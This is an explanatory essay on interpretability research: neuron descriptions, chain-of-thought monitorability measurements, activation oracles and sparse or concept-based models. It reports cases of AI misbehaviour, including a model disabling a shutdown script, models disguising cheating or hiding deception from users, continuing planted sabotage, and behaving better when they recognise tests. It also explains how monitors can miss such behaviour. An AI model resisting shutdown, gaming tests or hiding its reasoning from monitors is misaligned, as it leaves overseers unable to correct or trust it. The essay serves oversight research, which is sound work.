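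### Ordinary text and strange text

The results may also depend on the text the models were given. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people need interpretability most in unfamiliar situations. It asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still be accurate on other material, such as nonsense text, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and puzzles with patterns the model can learn only from the prompt.

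This objection identifies the right test for the descriptions, though it doesn't show that they would fail. A neuron that has always responded to dates might do something quite different when a prompt contains the date that triggers a hidden behaviour. Texts that an AI writes to activate a neuron go slightly beyond ordinary data, but the AI still bases them on what it expects from the neuron's description.

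Other research still finds many polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most important for a given concept consistently respond to other concepts too. However, the strength of the response often differs by concept, with little overlap, so a moderate response might indicate one concept and a strong response another. If so, someone who knows the ranges could still interpret a neuron that responds to several concepts. This fits Goodfire's finding that strong activity is easier to describe, but researchers who look only at strong activity may also miss some of what a neuron does.

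Superposition may also occur somewhere other than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the *residual stream*, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In Qwen3-32B, more than 1.6 million neurons write to a stream 5,120 numbers wide, or 320 neurons for each number, which creates far more pressure for information to overlap in the stream than in the neurons. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the network would probably lose more by correcting the resulting errors than it gained from superposition.

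If this is right, both sides are partly correct. Researchers could read the neurons directly, but they would still need a way to untangle the stream that carries information between them. They would have to do both to follow a long computation.

The two companies best known for interpretability have meanwhile moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. That shift had been under way for a year, so Shone and Dunlap's new results about neurons didn't prompt it. But the results, published ten days before Lindsey's announcement, evidently hadn't reversed it either.

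### Does interpretability dip and then recover?

An older conjecture, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), is that interpretability falls, rises, and then falls again as networks improve. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are harder because they have begun to form concepts but lack the capacity to get them right. Still better models are easier again because they learn clearer concepts, often the same ones people use. Models beyond human ability become harder to understand as they develop concepts that people don't have.

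The fall and recovery would explain why researchers in 2023 found so few readable neurons in GPT-2 XL while those in 2026 found so many in Qwen3-32B. According to Gao Yunyi, Cammarata has also said that better models are easier to interpret. But the tools improved greatly over the same period. Auditing GPT-2 XL with the 2026 methods could separate the two explanations. If most of its neurons were readable too, that would mean the dip was mainly due to the older tools, whereas if they were still unreadable, it would mean better models are easier to interpret.

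We have a partial answer for image models. Gao Yunyi reports that better tools made the original InceptionV1 much more readable, but Cammarata found that its deepest layers were still messy when he retrained it. Changing the design removed most of the mess without making the network larger. Size hardly mattered across the 300-fold range he tested, which counts against a dip in interpretability caused by size alone. Ability is different from size, though, and the better designs made the networks both better at their task and easier to read.

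The other evidence doesn't settle whether interpretability dips and then recovers as models get stronger. The lower scores for larger models in 2023 fit the first half of the dip, but they may instead reflect poor descriptions by GPT-4. Zimmermann and colleagues found no recovery in image models that were much more accurate than GoogLeNet. Nobody has yet had people predict what each neuron will do, using the same test, across a long series of models from very weak to very strong.

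These studies also leave the last part of the conjecture untested, because they checked only whether neurons represent things that people already recognise, such as V shapes, Colorado or the name John. If a model had developed a better way of reasoning about mathematics, its neurons might be just as orderly, but people would have no label for them. Researchers would either count those neurons among the 2% to 4% that are not yet understood or, worse, give them a familiar label that only roughly fits.

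## Can written reasoning and AI-made explanations keep people informed?

An engineer who wants to know why a language model gave a strange answer can read the model's chain of thought, or have another AI model examine the first one and report in ordinary language. Either method takes minutes, however large the model is, so engineers rarely start by studying its neurons. If such explanations were reliable, people could keep up with models they could never study neuron by neuron.

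### Why written reasoning can be informative

A chain of thought can reveal how a model reached its answer because the model often needs it to get there. A language model produces one token at a time, and the calculations for each token pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it has to write something. When Claude worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin both fitted into these layers. A long proof doesn't fit, so the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back as it goes. If it makes a mistake or takes a forbidden shortcut in a step it has to write down, a reader can notice.

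Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which reading a model's chain of thought worked well. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it not to resist. This looked like self-preservation, but the chain of thought suggested that Gemini was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini then always complied.

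But a model can settle on an easy answer internally and write a justification afterwards. It can also leave out something that influenced it. Suppose a doctor asks a model to choose between two diagnoses and mentions that a colleague favours the second. The model might choose the second because of that remark, but mention only the symptoms in its explanation. Everything it wrote could be true, but a reader would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the remark.

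Training can make this worse. If developers reward chains of thought that look good, a model may learn to write good-looking reasoning regardless of what it is actually doing.

### How to measure monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well somebody who sees a model's outputs, its written reasoning or both can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports detailed measurements for a model that the company released in September 2026. In each test, Astra did a task, and then a second model, the *monitor*, answered a question about what Astra had done. The questions were of three kinds:

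- **Influence.** The researchers changed something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the change had affected Astra's answer.
- **Process.** Astra solved a problem with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems, and the monitor had to identify the steps it took.
- **Outcome.** The monitor had to say whether Astra's work had some property that the researchers could check, such as cheating on a coding task.

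The score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 0. A coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and varied what the monitor could see.

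| What the monitor saw | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
| --- | --- |
| Only the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Only actions and final answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

The bottom row matters most in practice, because OpenAI's own monitoring of Astra uses everything.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly so, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When the researchers compared long chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but not in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the justification in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion.

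In coding tasks that had no honest solution, Astra also tended to describe a workaround as a normal way of dividing code into modules, while Sol more openly called it bypassing a restriction. A reader can miss cheating described in Astra's terms, even though the model has written it down.

The improvement in the middle row is only partly good news. In two environments, Astra's final answers mentioned more often what had influenced them, so readers would have been better informed. But in a third, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation, and in two more the difference came from the monitor's errors about Sol.

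The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so all these scores measure what an AI monitor could detect. A person who spent an hour on a conversation might notice things that it missed, but nobody can spend that long on each of millions of conversations.

### Is written reasoning becoming less useful?

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their written reasoning. The researchers gave each model ordinary exam questions along with an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to write it entirely in lower case. Failure is reassuring, because a model that can't follow such an instruction while it reasons probably can't shape its reasoning to mislead a reader either.

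GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one physics problem, the models had to alternate capital and small letters. Much of GPT-5.5's chain of thought was about whether to follow this instruction, and it ultimately didn't. Astra alternated the letters from the first word and still solved the problem.

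Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. One measure is the *time horizon*, roughly how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks the model is likely to complete. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. If an earlier model could manage only three-minute tasks this way, the new one could manage half-hour tasks, and a reader would see none of the reasoning behind them.

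OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased. It rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, alongside Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. The researchers are fairly confident that they didn't cause the increase by grading chains of thought directly, and quite confident that changes to the network's design didn't cause it.

More encouragingly, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside text about something else. So if a task is hard enough to require a chain of thought, the relevant steps should still appear there. But this applies to fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

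OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it behaved better than Sol in tests. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags, and Astra was harder to monitor even when the monitor could see everything. Astra also did better in other tests that checked its actions directly, so the improvement is probably real, but the drop in flags may overstate it.

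*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on these results, predicts that within a year people will very probably no longer be able to rely on chains of thought as they do now. That is possible, but OpenAI compared monitorability itself across only two models, and developers can respond. The company is looking for ways to reverse the change in future training. It has also said that it won't accept further decline beyond some limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

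Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, raised similar worries. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* summarises one in which researchers had the model continue work that already contained small attempts to compromise research. The later of two versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, what it told users was much more likely to contradict its chain of thought. Reading the reasoning would have helped in those cases, because it revealed what the model hid from users. But *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes a finding from the same report in which the chain of thought looked innocent too. The researchers noticed the deception only because they had tools for reading the model's internal activity.

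### Asking a model about its own activity

One such tool is the *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about the internal activity, or activations, of another copy of itself. Anthropic published research on these oracles in December 2025. In outline, they work like this:

1. Researchers run a model on some text and record its activity at one layer, which gives a list of numbers for each token.
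2. They put these numbers into a second copy of the model, in place of some words in its prompt, and add a question in plain English.
3. They train the second copy on questions with known answers. For example, the original text might have included an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the question might be what style the model is about to use. The oracle sees only the activity, not the instruction.
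4. They then ask questions that they can't answer themselves, such as whether the model is pursuing a goal it hasn't mentioned.

To test whether oracles trained on easy questions also work on hard ones, the researchers used models with planted secrets. They had trained one, for instance, to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles had not been trained on activity from models with this sort of extra training, but they could often recover what it had added. In four such tests, the best oracles did at least as well as the other methods that use internal activity, and in three of the four they matched or beat every method the researchers tried.

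However, an oracle gives a fluent answer even when the activity doesn't contain the information needed to answer. For example, if the activity shows that the text is about a hospital, an oracle asked whether the model is concerned for the patient can sensibly guess "yes" without knowing anything about the model's concerns. Researchers can detect some guessing by asking the same question with activity from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from the activity.

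### Compressing activity into words

A *natural language autoencoder*, a tool from 2026, needs no list of questions and answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a written description takes the place of the list of features. It consists of two language models, a *verbaliser* and a *reconstructor*:

1. The verbaliser receives a list of numbers, x, that records the model's activity at one token, and writes a short description.
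2. The reconstructor sees only this description and produces its own list, x̂, as its best guess at x.
3. Training rewards both of them for making the error, ‖x − x̂‖², small. This is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

The numbers are hard to rebuild from a vague description, so the verbaliser has to put information about the activity into words. Researchers can measure how much a description captures by comparing the error in the rebuilt numbers with the error from always guessing the average activity. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and using the description gives an error of 3, the description has captured 70% of the variation.

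But training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model is handling a refund, and the verbaliser writes that it is "handling a refund for an angry customer" when nobody is angry. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore remarks about mood, the false detail doesn't lower the reward, so training won't remove it. The two models could also come to use a word in a sense of their own, so that a person would misunderstand a description from which the reconstructor produces the right numbers.

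*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related criticism: the verbaliser can make up the thoughts that people are trying to monitor, and nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activity that led to it. With a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, researchers can trace a feature to the exact numbers that switched it on.

The best remedy is to change the words and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. A researcher could replace "refund" with "exchange" in the description, have the reconstructor turn the edited text back into numbers, and put those numbers into the model. If the model then arranges an exchange, that part of the description meant what it seemed to mean. If changing "angry" to "cheerful" makes no difference, the researcher should be more suspicious of the description of the customer's mood.

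Automated descriptions of neurons, such as Goodfire's, explain the network's parts instead of its activity at one moment. The AI models or agents that write them usually need no special training. These descriptions are easier to check than accounts of what a model is thinking, because researchers can compare the activity they predict with the neuron's actual activity. They fail mainly on rare functions. For example, an agent that has seen hundreds of texts about Colorado may never see the one about a tornado.

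### Does Claude know when it is being tested?

Developers already use tools that read models' internal activity, because models can recognise tests and may behave better during them. According to akulakov, Anthropic's tools indicated that in about 29% of test sessions, Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested but didn't write this down. Someone who read only its chain of thought would have assumed that it was behaving normally in those sessions.

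For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined whether recognising a test had changed what the model did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test session, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools linked awareness of the test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of sessions reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This matters for the public too, because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

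cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. A model that thinks it is being tested might become more careful, or it might become more reckless because it believes nothing is real. The 43% doesn't distinguish between them. It also depends on the judge's opinion that the awareness and the choice were connected.

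An experiment can provide better evidence than that opinion, and Anthropic had already run one on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues recount that this model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests. When interpretability researchers found a pattern of activity that represented being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Subtracting a pattern can have side effects, so the 8% isn't an exact measure of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. But the experiment did show that the 0% was misleading, without requiring a complete explanation of the network.

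### Whose understanding is it?

When one AI explains another, a person may understand no more than before. Goodfire's agents can describe neurons faster than anybody can read the descriptions. Describing each direction of each neuron in Qwen3-32B would produce about 3.3 million descriptions. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 27 years of full-time work.

Whether the understood share has risen therefore depends on whether unread explanations count. Sharkey and colleagues' standard is whether people can use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict or control it. People can do this with a description they look up when needed, just as engineers can use documentation they haven't memorised. If they only ask another AI whether everything is fine and accept the answer, they don't gain that understanding. The answer may be enough for safety if it is reliable, but then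 they need to establish that it is.

People can also understand an explanation perfectly when it is wrong. A fluent AI-written explanation could easily give them the same false confidence that programmers had about those 50 Java functions.

### Checking explanations that people cannot follow

Some explanations may be correct but too long or too strange for anyone to check step by step. The usual reply is that people can test an explanation without following it. They can work out what it implies for untried cases, run those cases, and count how often it was right. They can also change the part of the network the explanation identifies and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

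Suppose an AI investigator reports that a model refuses certain requests because it mistakes them for tests. If that explanation is right, subtracting the model's internal pattern for "this is a test" should reduce refusals of those requests and leave other refusals unchanged. Even if the report runs to thousands of pages, a person can check both predictions in an afternoon without reading it.

Researchers can also use planted flaws to test the investigator itself. Suppose an AI investigator finds a hidden flaw in 80% of the models that have one and wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of those that don't. If one model in a hundred has such a flaw, then among 1,000 models the investigator will correctly flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about one report in seven will be correct. A clean result is more useful, because it lowers the chance of a flaw from 1% to about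 0.2%.

This arithmetic works only if real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody can guarantee that. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model explicitly telling itself to lie. It would do very well on a test full of such cases but fail on a model that deceives people strategically.

Tests of predictions have the same weakness. If an investigator never tries an input from 2024, its explanation can predict every tested case correctly and still miss that the model writes insecure code in that year. People could have one AI choose the cases and another write the explanation, so that neither can avoid cases the explanation would get wrong. But models trained in similar ways may overlook the same things, and an investigator that was trying to mislead people could give accurate explanations wherever it expected a test. People should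 therefore keep some test cases hidden from both AIs.

Testing can show that an explanation is good enough for some purpose, such as deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't make anyone understand it. A company could end up with thoroughly tested explanations of its models but no employee who could say in their own words how the models work.

### Two large teams change their aims

Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both given reasons for no longer trying to explain their models completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind announced an approach they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of very advanced AI and choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that problem. They then try the simplest methods first, such as reading the chain of thought.

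They gave two reasons. First, AI was advancing quickly, which created new problems to work on and perhaps left little time. Second, near-complete explanations still seemed far out of reach, while partial ones had already proved useful, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and that he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking.

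The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for this. The researchers spent much of 2024 on them and kept reducing the error in how they reconstructed a model's activity. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before the autoencoders became useful. The researchers learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but other methods worked better when the researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

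Anthropic gave similar reasons in its December 2026 announcement. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for models in use on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The two teams work somewhat differently, however. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful while searching for one, and worries about focusing on them too much.

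In effect, both teams now choose which parts of a model to explain instead of trying to explain as much of it as possible. This fits Amodei's idea of a race to a threshold, because people might catch the most dangerous problems while understanding a small share of the model. But they would need to know in advance which parts matter.

### The case for the older aim

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the DeepMind announcement that people can rarely say beforehand what a great discovery will be good for. Even after they had formed their theories, Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how those theories would change the world. If researchers pursue only what they expect to be useful within ten years, he argued, they may never find the principles that would make intelligence understandable. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements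 and that these can reduce the risks from AI substantially.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new, pragmatic approach favours the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and the pragmatic approach compares the results with those of less demanding methods that ignore the internals, such as rewording a prompt. Only projects that win this comparison continue, even if others taught people more about how models work.

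Nanda and colleagues concede part of this. They don't rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time, and they think some researchers should continue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They argue that the field did too much of it because researchers enjoy it most. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding, as blind trials with planted flaws do.

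The results for Astra, published nine months later, weaken the pragmatic case in one respect. Reading the chain of thought was among the methods that took the least effort, and it solved the puzzle about Gemini and the shutdown script. If models write down less of their reasoning, that method will solve fewer such puzzles. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining chains of thought. Tools that translate activity into text are the obvious candidates, but they don't require complete explanations, so Astra is a stronger argument for studying models' internals than for returning to the older aim of explaining them completely.

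The strongest reason to continue with that aim is probably that a proxy task can only represent a danger somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's researchers could subtract the pattern for being tested because they knew to look for it. A fuller account of a model could reveal problems nobody suspected, and sparse autoencoders have occasionally done something like this on a small scale. Nanda and colleagues still support using them that way, provided researchers judge the autoencoders by what they help discover and not by how accurately they rebuild the model's activity.

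## Which remedies from software work on trained networks?

Programmers write code so that other people can follow it, and they tidy it when it gets tangled, rather than relying only on explanations written afterwards. Researchers have tried to do the same with neural networks, by training them to have a simpler structure or by simplifying networks that already work.

| Remedy in software | Nearest equivalent for a network | Main cost or limit |
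| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared conventions | Training the network to use a fixed list of named concepts | It covers only the concepts on the list |
| Fewer dependencies | Setting most connections to zero | It can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power |
| Modules and interfaces | Training separate parts for separate jobs | Changing one part can still affect others |
| Refactoring | Simplifying a trained network | The simpler version may work differently |
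| Automated tests | Behavioural evaluations | There is no full specification to test against |
| Types | Software that checks the format of a model's output | It doesn't reach inside the network |
| Code review | Reviewing the training data and methods | Nobody can review the parameters line by line |
| Documentation | AI-written descriptions of neurons and activity | They may be wrong, and people may not read them |

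### Giving a network a fixed vocabulary

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a study by a company that builds its own language models, reports that these models become easier to interpret as they grow. The company decides on a vocabulary of concepts before training, much as the designers of Unix settled on conventions at the start. The method works like this:

1. AI models tag passages of text with topics and group the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine".
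2. A small model labels all the training text with these concepts. For Steerling-8B, the company's largest model, that meant about 11 billion passages.
3. The language model processes text as usual, but just before the output an extra module rebuilds its internal activity as a sum of three parts, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.
4. Training rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts, rebuilding its activity accurately, and keeping k̂ and û from carrying the same information.

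Here k̂ contains the known concepts from the library, û contains about 100,000 more that the model learns on its own, and the residual, ε, is whatever remains. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score it gives each possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. For example, when a user asked Steerling-8B whether to put all their savings into one stock, the largest contributions to part of its answer came from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

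Because AI wrote the labels, Guide Labs checked them with people. Its technical report on these models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a study in which people saw only the words most typical of a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and no coherent one in 17%. In a blind comparison, raters scored how well labels fitted the words, giving the AI's labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by people 3.50. So the labels are mostly sensible, but some of the concepts behind them are vague.

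A fixed vocabulary also helps keep researchers' knowledge from going out of date when a new model replaces an old one. Two models trained this way will have different parameters, but both have a place for "state elections", and researchers know where to find it.

### A scaling law for interpretability

The researchers measured four properties in models of different sizes. They then used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling-8B.

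| Measure | Question | Better if | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept loss | Does the model detect the right labelled concepts? | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Do known and discovered concepts overlap? | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | What share of a prediction comes through concepts and not the residual? | Higher | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | Do the words a concept promotes match its label, on a scale from 1 to 5? | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

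All four improved as the researchers used more computing power for training. At first they fitted each measure, m, with a formula that depends only on computing power, C:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

Here e is the value the measure approaches as C grows, and β determines how fast. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise.

But C is roughly 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore uses as much computing power as one with 2 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, and this formula gives them the same score. The researchers' second formula separates the two:

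m(P,D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β))

If α is 0.3, making the model ten times larger roughly halves the first term in the brackets, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, and leaves the second unchanged. Separating size from data raised R² (the share of the variation between models that the formula explains) from 0.49–0.75 to 0.62–0.94. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because the second formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three.

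Larger models were mainly better at detecting the labelled concepts and separating known concepts from discovered ones. More data mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels. Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more capacity to represent concepts, while more data clarifies what those concepts mean.

The predictions for Steerling-8B are better evidence than the fit. According to the technical report, the smaller models covered only about a 30-fold range of computing power, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. Three of the four predictions were close. But the overlap between known and discovered concepts rose sharply late in Steerling-8B's main training run, which Guide Labs blamed partly on a training schedule that had looked harmless in small models. The company then added a second penalty on overlap in a later stage of training, so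 the result for independence is partly due to a change of method.

The data also can't show where the improvement will stop. For concept alignment, the formula levels off at about 3.9 in one family of models and at a perfect 5 in the other.

### What the four measures miss

The library stays at 33,000 concepts while the models grow. A larger model may detect those concepts more accurately and also learn millions of others that aren't in the library. All four measures could then improve while people understand a smaller share of the model's concepts. If even a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei says it may, the library covers about 0.003% of them.

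Concept contribution doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts discovered concepts as well as known ones. Suppose known concepts contribute 2 units to a prediction, discovered concepts 6 and the residual 2. The measure is 0.8, although only a fifth of the prediction comes through concepts that have names. Removing the residual would have raised the measure to 1, but the researchers kept the residual because the model performed worse without it.

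Most of the labels also describe what a text is about. Of the 33,732 labels in the full list, only eight are for categories relevant to alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals people want it to. A label for the topic of deception would be active both when a model writes about deception and when it deceives its user, two cases an inspector would want to tell apart.

The module also explains only the last step. If the model outputs "Austin" as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module might show that "Texas" contributed to the answer. It can't show how the earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas.

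The commentary *Steerling-8B* also objects that training a model's activity to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The objection is partly wrong, because the concepts feed directly into the output. But the activity labelled "shopping" may also carry information unrelated to shopping. Guide Labs acknowledges this risk and limited it in the main training run by often replacing the model's own concept values with the correct labels.

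The law shows that a company can build a particular interface into its models and that the interface works better as the models grow. The measures test that interface, as Guide Labs itself says, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Steerling-8B also has less than a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

The module seems to reduce ability only modestly. Models with it predicted text slightly worse than models without it, and the gap didn't grow over the range the researchers tested. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek 7B and LLaDA 8B, which are similar in size but had used about twice as much computing power, averaged 49.3% and 61.8%. These models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show the module's effect. The module's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, to about 4% in Steerling-8B, but only because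 the library doesn't grow with them.

### Cutting most of the connections

Researchers can reduce the number of connections between a network's parts instead of naming its concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights (the parameters that connect one part to another) and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

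For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. On average, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determined the closing mark.

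A harder task was to decide how many brackets should close a list. The model estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list would dilute this average, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail to recognise nested lists when they got long. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that mistake. Using the mechanism to predict a mistake in unfamiliar conditions is strong evidence of understanding.

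These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. One of the researchers calls this "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 had thousands of times as many. They don't expect these sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

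Sparsity doesn't have to take so much computing power. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that when training data is limited, sparse models can match ordinary ones with 8 to 10 times less computing power for training. But the amount of sparsity was chosen for efficiency, not to make the models readable. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), limiting how many neurons could be active at once made a model's neurons much easier to label. Moderately widening the model could make up for the ability it lost, even under extreme limits. This may be a way to get readable neurons with less computing power, though it doesn't remove the connections between them.

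### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was mixed on the third. But the method for finding circuits deletes parts of a model until only a few remain, and these may work differently from the full model.

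In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that would perform an absurd task. Where a sentence needed "he" or "she", the circuit had to produce "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. The method found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time and used only about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders. When both had the same gender, many of the circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, as if they predicted the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person named. The full model gave the right pronoun 81%, so anyone who trusted those circuits would have attributed to the model a rule it didn't follow.

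Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but not necessarily sparse training itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. An AI model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a word like 'shouted'". The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most a quarter.

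| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand. But even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

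### Can a network have modules?

Mixture-of-experts models look modular, but training decides what each subnetwork does, and the division of work needn't match any that people would recognise.

Some separation arises without anyone planning it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a finding by Orgad and colleagues that, in ordinary language models, the ability to produce harmful text depends on a compact set of weights that researchers can remove. These weights resemble a software module but have no interface, so people have to test whether removing them damages anything else.

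Changing a named concept can still affect unrelated outputs. When Guide Labs' researchers subtracted the concept for publishing from Steerling-8B's output, words such as "Penguin" and "ISBN" became less likely, as intended. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been making them less likely. The researchers fixed this by subtracting only the concept's positive effects. They could see the side effect and its cause in this model, which is an advantage over an ordinary network.

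Goodfire proposes using such knowledge during training, an approach it calls *intentional design*. Researchers would divide a model into meaningful parts, work out which parts a piece of training data would change, and block the changes they don't want. Training GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, made it hostile in unrelated conversations. If intentional design worked, developers could train a model on such code without that side effect. Goodfire calls this a long-term goal.

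### Rewriting a network that already works

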